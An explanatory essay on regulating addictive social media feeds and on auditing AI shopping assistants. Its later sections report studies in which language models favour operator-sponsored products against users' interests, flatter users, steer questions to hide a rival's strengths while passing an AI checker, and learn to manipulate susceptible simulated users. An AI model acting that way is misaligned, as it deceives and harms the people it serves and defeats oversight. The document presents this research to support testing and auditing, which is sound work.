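The European Commission opened its investigation of TikTok on February 19, 2024, according to IT-Online. It issued preliminary findings on how the app holds people's attention on February 6, 2026. *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026) lists infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and the highly personalised recommender system among the addictive features. The Commission argues that some of these features put the brain into "autopilot mode" by constantly rewarding people with new content, which may lead to compulsive behaviour and weaken self-control.

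The legal complaint is that TikTok did not properly assess the harm these features could do, and ignored signs of compulsive use such as how long minors spend on the app at night and how often people open it. The complaint is also that TikTok's countermeasures seemed ineffective, because people can easily dismiss the screen-time tools, and parental controls take time and skill to set up. TikTok's one-hour reminder barely reduced teenagers' use, which supports the point about screen-time tools.

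The Commission wants TikTok to disable key features such as infinite scroll "over time", introduce effective screen-time breaks, including at night, and adapt its recommender system. A TikTok spokesperson told Gizmodo that the Commission's findings were "categorically false and entirely meritless" and that the company would challenge them by every available means.

The findings of November 6 concern the ranking itself. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* says that the more a user interacts with one type of content, the more of it the algorithm recommends. This can be harmful when the content is about sadness, isolation or body image. Bot Mutiny's *TikTok For You Feed Breaches DSA, EU Finds* (2026) quotes passages of the full press release in which the Commission adds that the system counts repeated viewing of potentially triggering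 videos as "positive signs of interest".

*EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful 'rabbit holes'* (Martin, 2026) reports that investigators analysed about 20,000 videos with help from psychologists and psychiatrists. They chose videos that were legal and within TikTok's rules because the alleged harm comes from repetition. They concluded that TikTok's efforts to vary the feed don't work, that refreshing it helps only briefly, and that the "not interested" button loses its effect after a while. Officials have kept the test methods secret so that platforms can't game them. TikTok can examine the evidence, but independent researchers can't yet repeat the tests.

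The main change requested of TikTok is to rely on what users explicitly say they want instead of signals such as viewing time. This would help someone who lingers on sad videos without wanting more of them, but it would do less for a teenager with an eating disorder who sincerely asks for dieting videos. Such a feed would therefore still need to limit repetition.

Isola (2026), in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*, examines how TikTok assessed the problem in its 2025 risk report. The company acknowledged that repeatedly viewing what it calls "Concentrated Content" can affect well-being even when each video follows the rules. But it rated this risk only as part of a broad category that also includes extended use and social comparison, which it put at medium-high before its countermeasures and medium after them.

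That lower rating was based partly on the number of rule-breaking videos TikTok had removed. As Isola points out, the measures against repetition apply to videos that TikTok doesn't remove, so removals can't show whether those measures work. The report also doesn't say how much repetition TikTok tolerates. Even if the system never showed two sad videos in a row, every third video could be sad, and a teenager who watched 300 videos in an evening would see 100 sad ones.

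TikTok rejected the November findings too, and none of the Commission's conclusions is final. TikTok can reply in writing, and the Commission must consult a board of national regulators before it decides whether to fine the company. Martin counts three findings in 2026, including one in July on the protection of minors. The Zentrum für Digitalrechte und Demokratie's *EU-Kommission entdeckt bei TikTok das Kaninchenloch* (2026) counts five since the case began, and complains that they have not yet had far-reaching consequences for the company. TikTok settled the advertising transparency part of the case in December 2025 by making binding commitments.

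### What the EU may require next

The Commission proposed a Digital Fairness Act on November 11, 2026. Parliament and the member states' governments still have to take positions on it, and it would apply only 12 months after entering into force, according to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026). It would cover any trader who sells to EU consumers, including streaming services that fall outside the DSA's rules for platforms.

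Article 17 would require services to let people turn off features that encourage compulsive use, such as autoplay and endless scrolling. *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) explains that the draft also treats a decision to continue using a service as a "transactional decision". Consumer law has mostly protected people when they buy something, but under the draft, a company that manipulates someone into scrolling for another hour could break the law even if that person spends no money.

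The Commission considered turning these features off by default for everyone but rejected this partly because it might disrupt business models and consumers' experience. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, fears a repeat of cookie banners, where companies made refusal so tedious that people blamed the privacy rules. She also worries that companies will use the off switch to defend manipulative design. In the Commission's consultation, 58% of respondents who supported EU action on addictive design preferred such features to be off by default. Those respondents already favoured regulation, so the figure is weak evidence of what consumers in general prefer.

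A second proposal, the KIDS Act of September 2026, would stop platforms from relying solely on engagement to recommend content to children. Officials told reporters that the TikTok investigation had directly inspired this rule. Read literally, "solely" would still allow a value formula that gave 99% of its weight to viewing time and 1% to a survey prediction, which would produce almost the same feed as engagement alone. The European Parliament's *New EU measures needed to make online services safer for minors* reports that its members called for a ban on all engagement-based recommendations for minors, as well as those based on profiling.

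### Verdicts and feed laws in the United States

In March 2026, juries in two states found against social media companies within two days of each other. A New Mexico jury found that Meta had broken the state's consumer-protection law and set penalties of $375 million. In Los Angeles, a jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in a case brought by a young woman who said their apps had harmed her as a child, and awarded her $6 million. Neither verdict changed how the companies' feeds work, because the juries decided only liability and money. New Mexico has since won a $25 billion judgment against Meta in a separate data-privacy case.

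California's law SB 976 prohibits platforms from giving minors an "addictive feed", meaning one personalised from their past behaviour, without verifiable parental consent. Stanciuc (2026), in *Judge won't block California's addictive-feeds law*, reports that the law also limits a minor's default feed to one hour a day and will require platforms to assess users' ages by 2027. On August 5, 2026, the federal judge Edward Davila refused to suspend these provisions while Meta, TikTok and YouTube challenge them. He ruled that the companies were unlikely to win their free-speech case, which he hasn't yet decided.

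### What Meta and TikTok agreed to

Three weeks later, on August 26, Meta settled with most of the states during a trial in Oakland, California, without admitting wrongdoing. Bansal and Hendrix (2026), in *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement*, report a settlement of up to $17.1 billion with 52 attorneys general, the states' chief legal officers. Keller (2026), in *A Close Read of Big TikTok and Meta Settlements Raises Important Questions*, counts 51, which matches the list of participants: 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories. Texas, New Mexico and Florida did not join.

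Only $12 billion of the money is guaranteed. About $5 billion more depends on whether TikTok, YouTube and Snap accept similar obligations. The American Enterprise Institute's *Meta’s Multistate Settlement over Alleged Harm to Minors and Deception* (2026) gives a total of about $18 billion because it includes Texas, which settled separately for $1 billion.

Under the settlement, teenagers can switch to a chronological feed that isn't personalised. Meta must also limit their night-time access and total daily use, hide like counts by default and prompt them to take breaks. If its rivals accept similar rules, the night-time block will get longer and the daily time limit will get shorter. But the personalised feed remains the default and the deal doesn't address infinite scroll, according to Jennifer King, a privacy researcher at Stanford whom Bansal and Hendrix interviewed.

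The compliance checks are stronger. Meta and the states jointly choose an independent auditor, who can examine the company's staff, systems, internal documents and raw data, and can report concerns directly to a committee of up to six attorneys general. Meta must produce a plan to correct any material weakness the auditor finds, but the auditor's other recommendations are not binding. Jeff Allen of the Integrity Institute, a non-profit, expects that the states will have to keep the reports confidential, in which case parents and outside researchers would be unlikely to see the data.

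TikTok settled with Alabama about a month later, agreeing to pay $116.2 million at first and another $183.8 million if enough other states settle. This means 61% of the money is conditional, compared with about 29% of Meta's, so Alabama has a strong financial reason to recruit other states. Some product terms match Meta's word for word, but Keller considers TikTok's commitments considerably weaker overall. Commission officials told reporters that the Alabama deal "does not go as deep" into the recommender system as their own case.

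Keller knows of no precedent for a company paying state officials to get rules imposed on its competitors. One practical argument for the arrangement is that a teenager whom Instagram locks out at night can open TikTok instead. But it also lets one company write the rules for an industry, and that company will tend to choose rules it can meet cheaply.

### How a company could comply without reducing harm

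These laws and settlements use five kinds of rule, and a company can obey any of them without making its feed much safer.

| Kind of rule | What an auditor could check | How a company could comply without reducing harm |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Whether the published description matches the code and its effects | Describe a harmful formula accurately |
| User choice | How easy the choice is, whether it lasts and how many people make it | Offer an alternative that hardly anyone picks |
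| No personalised feed for minors | Whether test accounts for minors get the same feed however they behave | Give every minor the same endless stream of popular videos |
| Limits on features | Whether the limit works on real phones, and how total use changes | Replace infinite scroll with a "more" button that people press without thinking |
| Required outcomes | Exposure calculated from raw logs, especially for the most exposed users | Define harmful content so narrowly that exposure falls only on paper |

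An auditor can test a disclosure by removing one input at a time and ranking the same posts again. Suppose a company lists viewing time fourth among its parameters. If removing it replaces 40 of the top 50 posts, while removing any of the first three replaces fewer than 10, the list is misleading. The auditor needs access to the working system for this test, because published code can leave out the trained model, as X's does.

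When users can choose whether their feed is personalised, the default matters more than the quality of the alternative. If switching off personalisation saves a person 20 minutes a day and 1% of people do it, average daily use falls by 12 seconds. If personalisation is off by default and 35% of people leave it off, as happened with like counts in Meta's test, average daily use falls by seven minutes. An auditor should also reopen the app the next day to check that it has kept the user's choice. In October 2025 an Amsterdam court ordered Meta to stop returning Dutch users to the profiled feed after they had chosen the non-profiled one.

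A ban on personalised feeds for minors is easier to test. An auditor can register two accounts as 15-year-olds, follow the same people from both, and have one linger on football and the other on dieting. If their feeds diverge, the company is still personalising. The ban should prevent the narrowing that audits of TikTok found, because the feed can no longer respond to what a sad teenager watches. It doesn't ensure that the unpersonalised feed is good, and it doesn't protect minors who have registered as adults.

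Limits on features are also easy to observe, but their effect depends on details that a law may not specify. For example, a requirement for breaks could be met by a prompt that users can dismiss with one tap or by a ten-minute lock on the app. The auditor should ask for a randomised test of each limit, and for data on second accounts, because a teenager who reaches the daily cap on one account may open another.

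Rules that require a particular outcome target the harm most directly, so it matters a great deal how that harm is defined. In Amnesty International's audit, about half of the potentially harmful videos had no listed term in their descriptions. Suppose a teenager sees 24 potentially harmful videos a day, and the company detects only the 12 with listed terms. If it halves those 12, it will report a 50% improvement, but the teenager will still see 18, only 25% fewer than before. An auditor can catch this by having people label a random sample of what teenagers saw, including videos that the company's program classed as harmless.

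I would combine a required outcome with a few firm limits on features. The limits are simple to enforce while companies and regulators argue over definitions, and measuring the outcome shows whether the limits achieve anything.

### Comparison groups as a legal duty

*Better Feeds*, a guide for legislators by Moehring and colleagues, contains the most developed proposal for outcome rules. It was published by the Knight-Georgetown Institute, a research centre on technology policy. The proposal would have platforms disclose the data and weights behind their rankings and the measures they use to judge their product teams. Users could choose a feed designed for long-term user value instead of engagement, and minors would get such a feed by default.

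The law would require the 12-month holdout groups that the report recommends, and an independent auditor would check the experiment. Suppose 12% of the teenagers in such a group use the app for over an hour after 11 p.m., compared with 15% of other teenagers. The year's changes then account for the extra three percentage points, or 30,000 teenagers in every million. Audits under the DSA don't currently have to produce such a figure.

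"Long-term user value" alone is too vague to enforce. A company could claim that retention measures it, although people may keep returning to an app that no longer benefits them much. The regulator would need to choose several measures in advance, including sleep and regret, so that the company couldn't pick whichever one had improved. The EU's guidelines for protecting minors distinguish engagement signals from explicit input such as survey answers. In a commentary on the guidelines, the Knight-Georgetown Institute welcomes this distinction and says that no earlier regulatory framework had made it. The guidelines also recommend that a user's feedback have a "lasting impact" on the feed. An auditor could test this by pressing "not interested" and counting similar videos for a month.

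A company can harm people in a comparison group by withholding protection from them. Martin describes an internal TikTok review concerning Chase Nasca, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in February 2022 after seeing a stream of videos about sadness and suicide. TikTok had withheld changes meant to prevent repeated exposure to harmful subjects from a control group of about 10% of users, which included him. Nobody can know whether those changes would have saved him. But a law that requires long-running comparison groups should apply to changes meant to raise use. It should let a company test a safety measure only briefly, with a rule for ending the test early if the measure works.

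### Free speech

The American companies' main legal defence is that ranking posts is speech. They rely on *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), in which the Supreme Court treated content moderation by platforms as protected expression. Judge Davila agreed that moderation can be expressive but held that personalisation is different. He wrote that a personalised feed is "merely a mirror" of what users seem to be interested in. For example, a platform shows someone cat videos because a model predicts that they will watch them, not to express its managers' opinion of cats.

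The distinction has some support in *Moody*, where the majority expressly left open the case of feeds that respond only to users' behaviour. Few real feeds work that way, however. People at Facebook decided that an angry reaction should count five times as much as a like, and later that it should count for nothing. The second decision looks like a judgement about what deserves attention.

Under Davila's reasoning, a company that ranks only for engagement would have a weak claim to free speech protection, while one that promotes civil posts because it values civility would have a stronger one. This may be acceptable, since a state has less reason to restrict the second feed. But a company could add a few editorial rules to an engagement formula to gain protection, and a court would then have to decide how many are enough.

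Young people have speech rights too, including a right to receive information. Recommendations may lead a teenager in a small town to a community they would never have known to search for. The counterargument is that SB 976 removes no posts, minors can still search for and follow accounts, and parents can consent to a personalised feed. This argument is weaker for a teenager whose parents would disapprove of their interest.

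The Commission likewise insists its case against TikTok is not about removing content. A limit on repeated videos about depression would still reduce the reach of people who describe their own illness honestly, and some viewers find comfort in their videos. Spacing those videos out is less restrictive than deleting them, and a company could exempt accounts that a user follows.

Keller argues that settlements let governments obtain restrictions that would be unconstitutional as laws, with no real opportunity for users to object. A company can agree to limits that a state would have no power to impose. Meta's settlement therefore doesn't support the claim by Haley Hinkle of Fairplay, a children's advocacy group, that the company has admitted law enforcers can regulate platform design. Keller's criticism would be weaker if the states published the auditor's reports and let users comment before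 the terms change.

### Privacy and age checks

Audits and research access require people outside the company to handle sensitive records, such as a teenager's history of watching videos about self-harm. Most of the checks described here don't need names, and many need only totals. An auditor can run the calculations on the company's own computers and take away only the results, as long as no group in them is so small that someone could be identified.

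Age checks are harder to reconcile with privacy, because adults may also have to prove their age under a rule meant for minors. Euronews (2026) describes self-reported birthdates as ineffective, but stricter methods make mistakes. Suppose a service has a million users, of whom 100,000 are minors, and its software estimates age from behaviour or a photograph. If it correctly identifies 95% of the minors and wrongly flags 5% of the adults, it will treat 95,000 minors and 45,000 adults as under 18. Nearly a third of the users it restricts will be adults, who must then show a document or accept a feed meant for minors, while 5,000 minors will be treated as adults.

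The EU's answer is an age-verification app, which can in principle check a person's document once and then tell each platform only that they are old enough. Privacy then depends on whether the app's provider can see which sites people visit. The European Parliament's *Children should be at least 16 to access social media, say MEPs* says that age checks must be accurate, must protect minors' privacy and don't excuse platforms from making their products safe.

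A company can avoid much of the problem of checking ages by giving everyone the safer settings and letting people change them. Adults could then change the settings in a few seconds without showing a passport, although a service that forbids minors to change them would still have to check the age of anyone who tries. The Commission considered a similar default for autoplay and endless scrolling in the Digital Fairness Act but rejected it.

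## Applying the same checks to conversational assistants

When Ana asks an assistant for a tent under £200 for a wet week in Scotland, the assistant goes through much the same stages as a feed. It searches for tents, which corresponds to candidate retrieval, then ranks them using her answers to its questions and information saved from earlier chats. It returns perhaps three tents with a reason for each, and buys one if she has authorised it to. The language model usually weighs the options as it writes, so an auditor has no value formula to read.

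Ana states her preferences in words, so the assistant doesn't have to guess them from clicks. But "a wet week" doesn't say how much extra weight she would carry to stay dry. A bad recommendation also matters more to her, since a poor tent wastes £180 while a poor post in a feed wastes a few seconds. The reasons the assistant gives can persuade her even if they don't explain its choice. She also sees only three of perhaps two hundred tents and can't scroll down to the rest.

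The assistant can also search several shops at once. *The User Asks, Platforms Compete* (2026) describes a market in which a person states a need before choosing a platform, and platforms then compete for attention. This arrangement weakens a shop's power to put its own goods first, but gives similar power to whoever runs the assistant.

### What sways a shopping agent

Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, built a mock shop to test what influences AI agents' choices. Each page showed eight products of one kind in two rows of four. They generated 500 pages for each of eight kinds of product, from toothpaste to washing machines, and randomly varied position, price, ratings, number of reviews and tags. The agent had to pick one product for a typical person. The table shows how these changes affected a product that an agent would otherwise choose 10% of the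 time.

| Change to the product | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Sponsored" tag | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |
| "Overall Pick" tag from the shop | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |
| Average rating 0.1 stars higher | 15.4% | 20.3% | 16.0% |

The researchers also expressed these effects as equivalent price rises. In their model, the "Overall Pick" tag adds 1.06 to a product's score with Claude Sonnet 4. A 92% price rise subtracts the same amount (1.62 × ln 1.92), so a seller with the tag could charge 92% more and still sell as many as without it. Moving from the bottom row to the top offset a price rise of roughly 100% with Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1, but only 17% with Gemini 2.5 Flash.

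Within a row, GPT-4.1 favoured the first column, Claude Sonnet 4 the middle two and Gemini 2.5 Flash the right-hand side. Telling the agents to ignore position made little difference. When Google replaced a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, the model's preference switched from the bottom row to the top, so test results for one version may not hold for the next.

Those models are now old, and position may matter less to newer ones. Wadi and Ma (2026), in *Does Rank Still Matter?*, found that agents look through more listings than people do, and that position affected the agents' final choices mainly when they ran at lower reasoning effort. But *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026) reports a strong bias towards the first item. It also expresses the effect of marketing cues as the price premium they can offset.

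Sellers can also tailor product descriptions to these agents. Allouah and colleagues had a second model rewrite one product's description, with instructions not to invent features. The product's market share rose by an average of 2.7 to 5.6 percentage points, depending on the buying agent. Three-quarters of the rewrites made no clear difference, but one raised a phone cover's share by 23.6 points. If every seller did this, the gains might largely cancel out.

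*Incumbent Advantage* (Chu and Hou, 2026) tested three models on skincare, where buyers can't easily judge quality before they buy. When all the products had the same specifications, the models recommended well-known brands every time. Reputation is evidence of quality, so a single recommendation of this kind may be sensible. But if every assistant makes the same choice, a good new brand never gets the first customers whose reviews would help it compete. Popularity bias builds up in a feed the same way.

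### Will everyone get the same tent?

Agents in the mock shop never chose some brands of stapler. *LLM Consumer Behavior Theory* (2026) reviews early evidence that agents' demand is more uniform than people's, and suggests that the leading models make similar choices partly because they are trained on overlapping data.

Matz, Klugescheid and colleagues (2025), in *The Basic B**** Effect*, tested variety both between people and within one person's choices. In their first study, GPT-4o repeatedly chose between two Facebook pages for each of 1,000 users. The user already followed both pages, so the test shows which of a person's real tastes an agent would drop. A generic agent, which knew nothing about the user, favoured popular pages by 0.21 SD compared with a random pick from each pair. An agent with a profile of the user favoured them by only 0.08 SD, but it narrowed the range of topics by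 0.31 SD, compared with 0.21 SD for the generic agent.

In the second study, 348 people each picked 10 to 15 films, books and podcasts from lists of 150, and agents picked for them from the same lists. The generic agent's choices were far more popular than people's own (by 2.2 SD) and slightly more varied. The personalised agent's choices were less popular than people's own (by 0.74 SD) and covered about as many topics, but appealed to a narrower range of personalities (by 0.18 SD). The two studies therefore differ on whether a personalised agent pushes people towards popular items, but both found some narrowing of each person's range. Agents that chose one item at a time narrowed it more than agents that chose the whole set at once, and developers can easily change which method an agent uses.

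### How advertising entered assistants

OpenAI began showing ads in ChatGPT in the United States on February 9, 2026, to logged-in adults on its free and cheapest paid plans. By August 11 it had also launched them in the United Kingdom, Mexico, Brazil, Japan and South Korea. Under the policy in OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), ads are labelled and visually separate from the answer, and they "do not influence the answers ChatGPT gives you". The company matches ads to the topic of the conversation, past chats and past reactions to ads. It doesn't place them near subjects such as health or politics, or show them to users it believes are under 18. It gives advertisers aggregate figures but doesn't let them see conversations.

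OpenAI's help page for advertisers, *Ads in ChatGPT*, states that ads appear below the response and that an auction weighted by relevance selects them. Axios' *OpenAI launches self-serve ad platform* (2026) reports a target of $2.5 billion in ad revenue this year and $100 billion by 2030. In September, OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI* announced a test of "Sponsored Agents", which lets someone who clicks an ad start a conversation with an agent that the advertiser sponsors.

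*Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026) summarises the official policies of other companies, which have chosen differently. Anthropic has promised to keep Claude free of ads and of advertisers' influence. Meta may use people's conversations with its AI to personalise content and ads across its platforms, but on its official pages it doesn't disclose any paid placement inside the answers. A chat about tents could therefore affect what Ana sees on Instagram, even if the chat contains no ads.

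Commissions create a different conflict, because the company earns money only if the user buys. When OpenAI introduced purchases inside ChatGPT in September 2025, it charged merchants a fee on each completed sale and said the fee did not influence product results. It also said that the ranking of merchants selling the same product could depend partly on whether they offered the in-chat checkout. A merchant could therefore gain from joining the scheme even if the fee itself had no effect.

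OpenAI reported in March 2026 that ads had not affected its measures of consumer trust and that people rarely dismissed them. These findings are weak evidence that the assistant's answers are independent of the ads, because people may keep trusting an assistant whose bias they haven't noticed.

### Does payment change the advice?

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, had 23 language models act as flight-booking assistants. The operator's instructions, which users don't see, suggested, but did not require, prioritising certain sponsoring airlines. Each model had to recommend either a cheap flight or a sponsored one that cost nearly twice as much. Eighteen of the 23 recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time. The rate was 83% for Grok 4.1 Fast, 50% for GPT-5.1, 37% for Gemini 3 Pro and 28% for Claude 4.5 Opus. On average, models recommended it to users who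 seemed well-off 64% of the time and to those who seemed poorer 49%.

This seems to contradict the mock shop result, where a "Sponsored" tag made agents less likely to choose a product. The results probably differ because the tag in the shop was a label on somebody else's page, whereas the sponsorship information in the flight test came with a request from the assistant's own operator. An agent that is sceptical of a shop's ads may still promote its operator's sponsors.

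*Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) repeated the flight test on ten openly available models and two older OpenAI ones. With GPT-3.5 Turbo, raising the commission from 1% to 20% changed the rate of sponsored recommendations by at most 7 percentage points, while raising the user's wealth from $500 to $200,000 changed it by about 80 points. It would therefore be unsafe to assume that a small commission has a small effect.

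Users could prevent most sponsored recommendations with a one-sentence request. When they asked for a neutral table of all the flights and then the cheapest acceptable one, sponsored recommendations from the ten open models fell from 46.9% to 1.0%. The paper's title credits the table, but asking only for the cheapest acceptable flight reduced the rate to 2.4%, so most of the benefit probably came from giving the assistant a clear criterion. Such a criterion is easier to give for a flight than for a tent, because the cheapest acceptable tent depends on what counts as acceptable.

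Those experiments had no human buyers, but *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) asked 2,012 regular readers to choose an e-book, which they could keep. The researchers had secretly marked a random fifth of the catalogue as sponsored, so about 20% of people would have chosen a sponsored book by chance. Identification in the table is the share of the books each person named as promoted that really were promoted, averaged across people. Anyone who noticed no bias counted as zero.

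| How the service promoted sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Identification of promoted books |
|---|---|---|
| Higher in ordinary search results | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| First in a chatbot's list, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Told to persuade, with labels and a warning | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Told to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Persuasion worked far better than position, and labels did not significantly reduce its effect. Clearly separated ads below an answer resemble the first two rows more than the last three. A conversation with a sponsored agent could be closer to the fourth row, since the person knows who is paying but may still be persuaded.

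The researchers also tested for regret by offering participants $1 in place of the book. Between 30% and 39% kept the book, with no significant difference between the groups. After participants learned which books were sponsored, the share keeping theirs fell by about 5 percentage points in each persuasion group, so most people who had kept their book stood by the choice. But the sponsored books were chosen at random, so on average they were no worse than the others, whereas real sponsors may pay most to promote products that would not sell on their merits.

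Payment can also influence which question an assistant asks. Li (2026), in *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel*, gives an example with two pairs of headphones. Pair A scores 9 out of 10 on one quality and 4 on comfort, while pair B scores 4 on that quality and 10 on comfort. Both score 6 on battery life. If the assistant asks only whether comfort matters more than battery life, a buyer who cares most about the first quality, then comfort, will truthfully say "comfort" and get pair B, although pair A suits them much better.

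In Li's test of 40 simulated cases, telling the model that asked the questions that the platform would benefit from a particular sale, but that it should remain helpful, changed no choices. Telling it to leave out the rival's main strength raised the share of choices that went to the sponsored option from 40% to 70%, even though the model that made the recommendation had no information about who the sponsor was. Another language model checked 20 of the steered recommendations and rated all of them as consistent with the conversation. Because the shoppers were artificial and the harmful instruction was explicit, the test shows how such steering could escape an audit but isn't evidence that any company does it.

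### Why approval can reward flattery

An assistant can give bad advice even without a sponsor, because developers train models partly on which answers people like. Suppose Ana is about to buy a tent that leaks and asks if it is a good choice. Of people in her position, 70% press thumbs-up when the assistant praises the tent and 50% when it advises against it. Training on those ratings, which people give before they use the tent, favours the praise. If they rated the answers after a week of rain, the figures might be 10% for the praise and 80% for the warning.

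OpenAI had this problem in April 2025, when it withdrew an update to GPT-4o days after releasing it because the update had made the model excessively flattering. OpenAI reported in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check. A/B tests suggested that users liked the update. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and released the update. As with Facebook's 2018 formula, the measures the company used to approve the change did not detect what was wrong with it.

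*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) measured flattery in 11 models. It used posts from a forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. When the forum had decided that they were, the models still told them they were not at fault 51% of the time. In experiments with people, flattering answers made participants surer that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. The answers also made them trust the AI more and rely on it more. A company that judged its assistant by trust or retention would count the increased trust and reliance as success.

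Users are often right, so an assistant that agrees with them isn't always flattering them. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) labels each claim a user makes by how valid it is, how much is at stake and how open the question is, so that a grader can tell deserved agreement from agreement where the user needed correcting.

An earlier experiment showed that the problem can go beyond flattery. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained models on feedback from simulated users. Even when only 2% of those users were susceptible to manipulation, the models learned to recognise and manipulate them while treating the others normally. An average over all users would hardly reveal this behaviour, which comes from the same incentive to change people that arises in feeds.

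### How to test an assistant

An assessor with access to the system can combine these methods:

1. **Record the criteria first.** Ask people what matters to them, and how much, before they talk to the assistant. Suppose Ana gives 60% of the weight to staying dry and 40% to a light pack. Tent A scores 9 and 5 out of 10 on these, or 7.4 overall. Tent B scores 6 and 8, or 6.8.
2. **Make the same request with and without a commission.** Assign the commission to a random tent, shuffle the order of the listings and keep everything else the same. If the assistant picks tent B in 30 of 100 runs without a commission and 40 of 100 with one, the gap could be chance, because the margin of error is about 13 percentage points. With 1,000 runs of each kind it is about 4.
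3. **Compare the result with the criteria, and read the questions.** A commission that moves Ana from tent A to tent B costs her 0.6 points. If the assistant asked only whether a light pack mattered more than colour, tent B would fit her answer perfectly, so checking the recommendation against the conversation would miss the loss.
4. **Test for flattery.** Repeat the request with one added sentence, in which Ana says she is leaning towards tent B. She has supplied no new facts about the tents, so a switch to B is a warning sign.
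5. **Measure variety across people.** Suppose the criteria of 1,000 people point to 40 different tents, and the most common suits 10% of them best. If the assistant recommends only five tents and gives one of them to 45% of people, it is narrowing their choices more than their needs justify.
6. **Check for regret later.** Ask people after the trip whether they would buy the tent again, and record returns. Then tell them about any commission and ask again. Comparing people randomly assigned to the two versions separates the effect of the commission from ordinary disappointment.

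The scoring should also be checked. Maier and colleagues had three language models classify the same 1,000 replies, and the share classed as sponsored recommendations ranged from 47% to 71%. Requiring the assistant to name one product in a fixed format avoids most of that uncertainty.

Outsiders can't switch a commission on and off, but they can run a partial version of this test using ads. ChatGPT's free users can opt out of ads in exchange for fewer messages, so an auditor could ask the same questions from free accounts with and without ads. Different answers would be evidence against the company's promise that ads don't influence answers, while identical answers would be weaker evidence for it, because a bias trained into the model would affect both accounts.

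### Assistants that filter a feed

An assistant can also protect people from another recommender system, as the browser extension Compass does by filtering YouTube Shorts. *Bonsai* (2025) describes a system that builds a social media feed from a person's written description of what they want. A language model turns the description into search terms and proposes sources, and the person decides which to include.

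People often leave gaps when they describe the feed they want. *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (Popowski, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that interviewed people about those gaps before building their Bluesky feeds. Participants significantly preferred these feeds to ones built from descriptions they had written alone. An assistant's questions can therefore help people as well as steer them, which is another reason to audit the questions.

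*Improving social media for democratic discourse* (2026) proposes keeping a log of everything a person has asked the feed to do, with controls to strengthen, weaken or change each instruction. Someone who asked for less politics before an election could find that instruction a year later and remove it. The log would be more useful if it also listed a sample of the posts each instruction had hidden. Otherwise, a filter for "less politics" could wrongly remove the local council's flood warnings without the person noticing.
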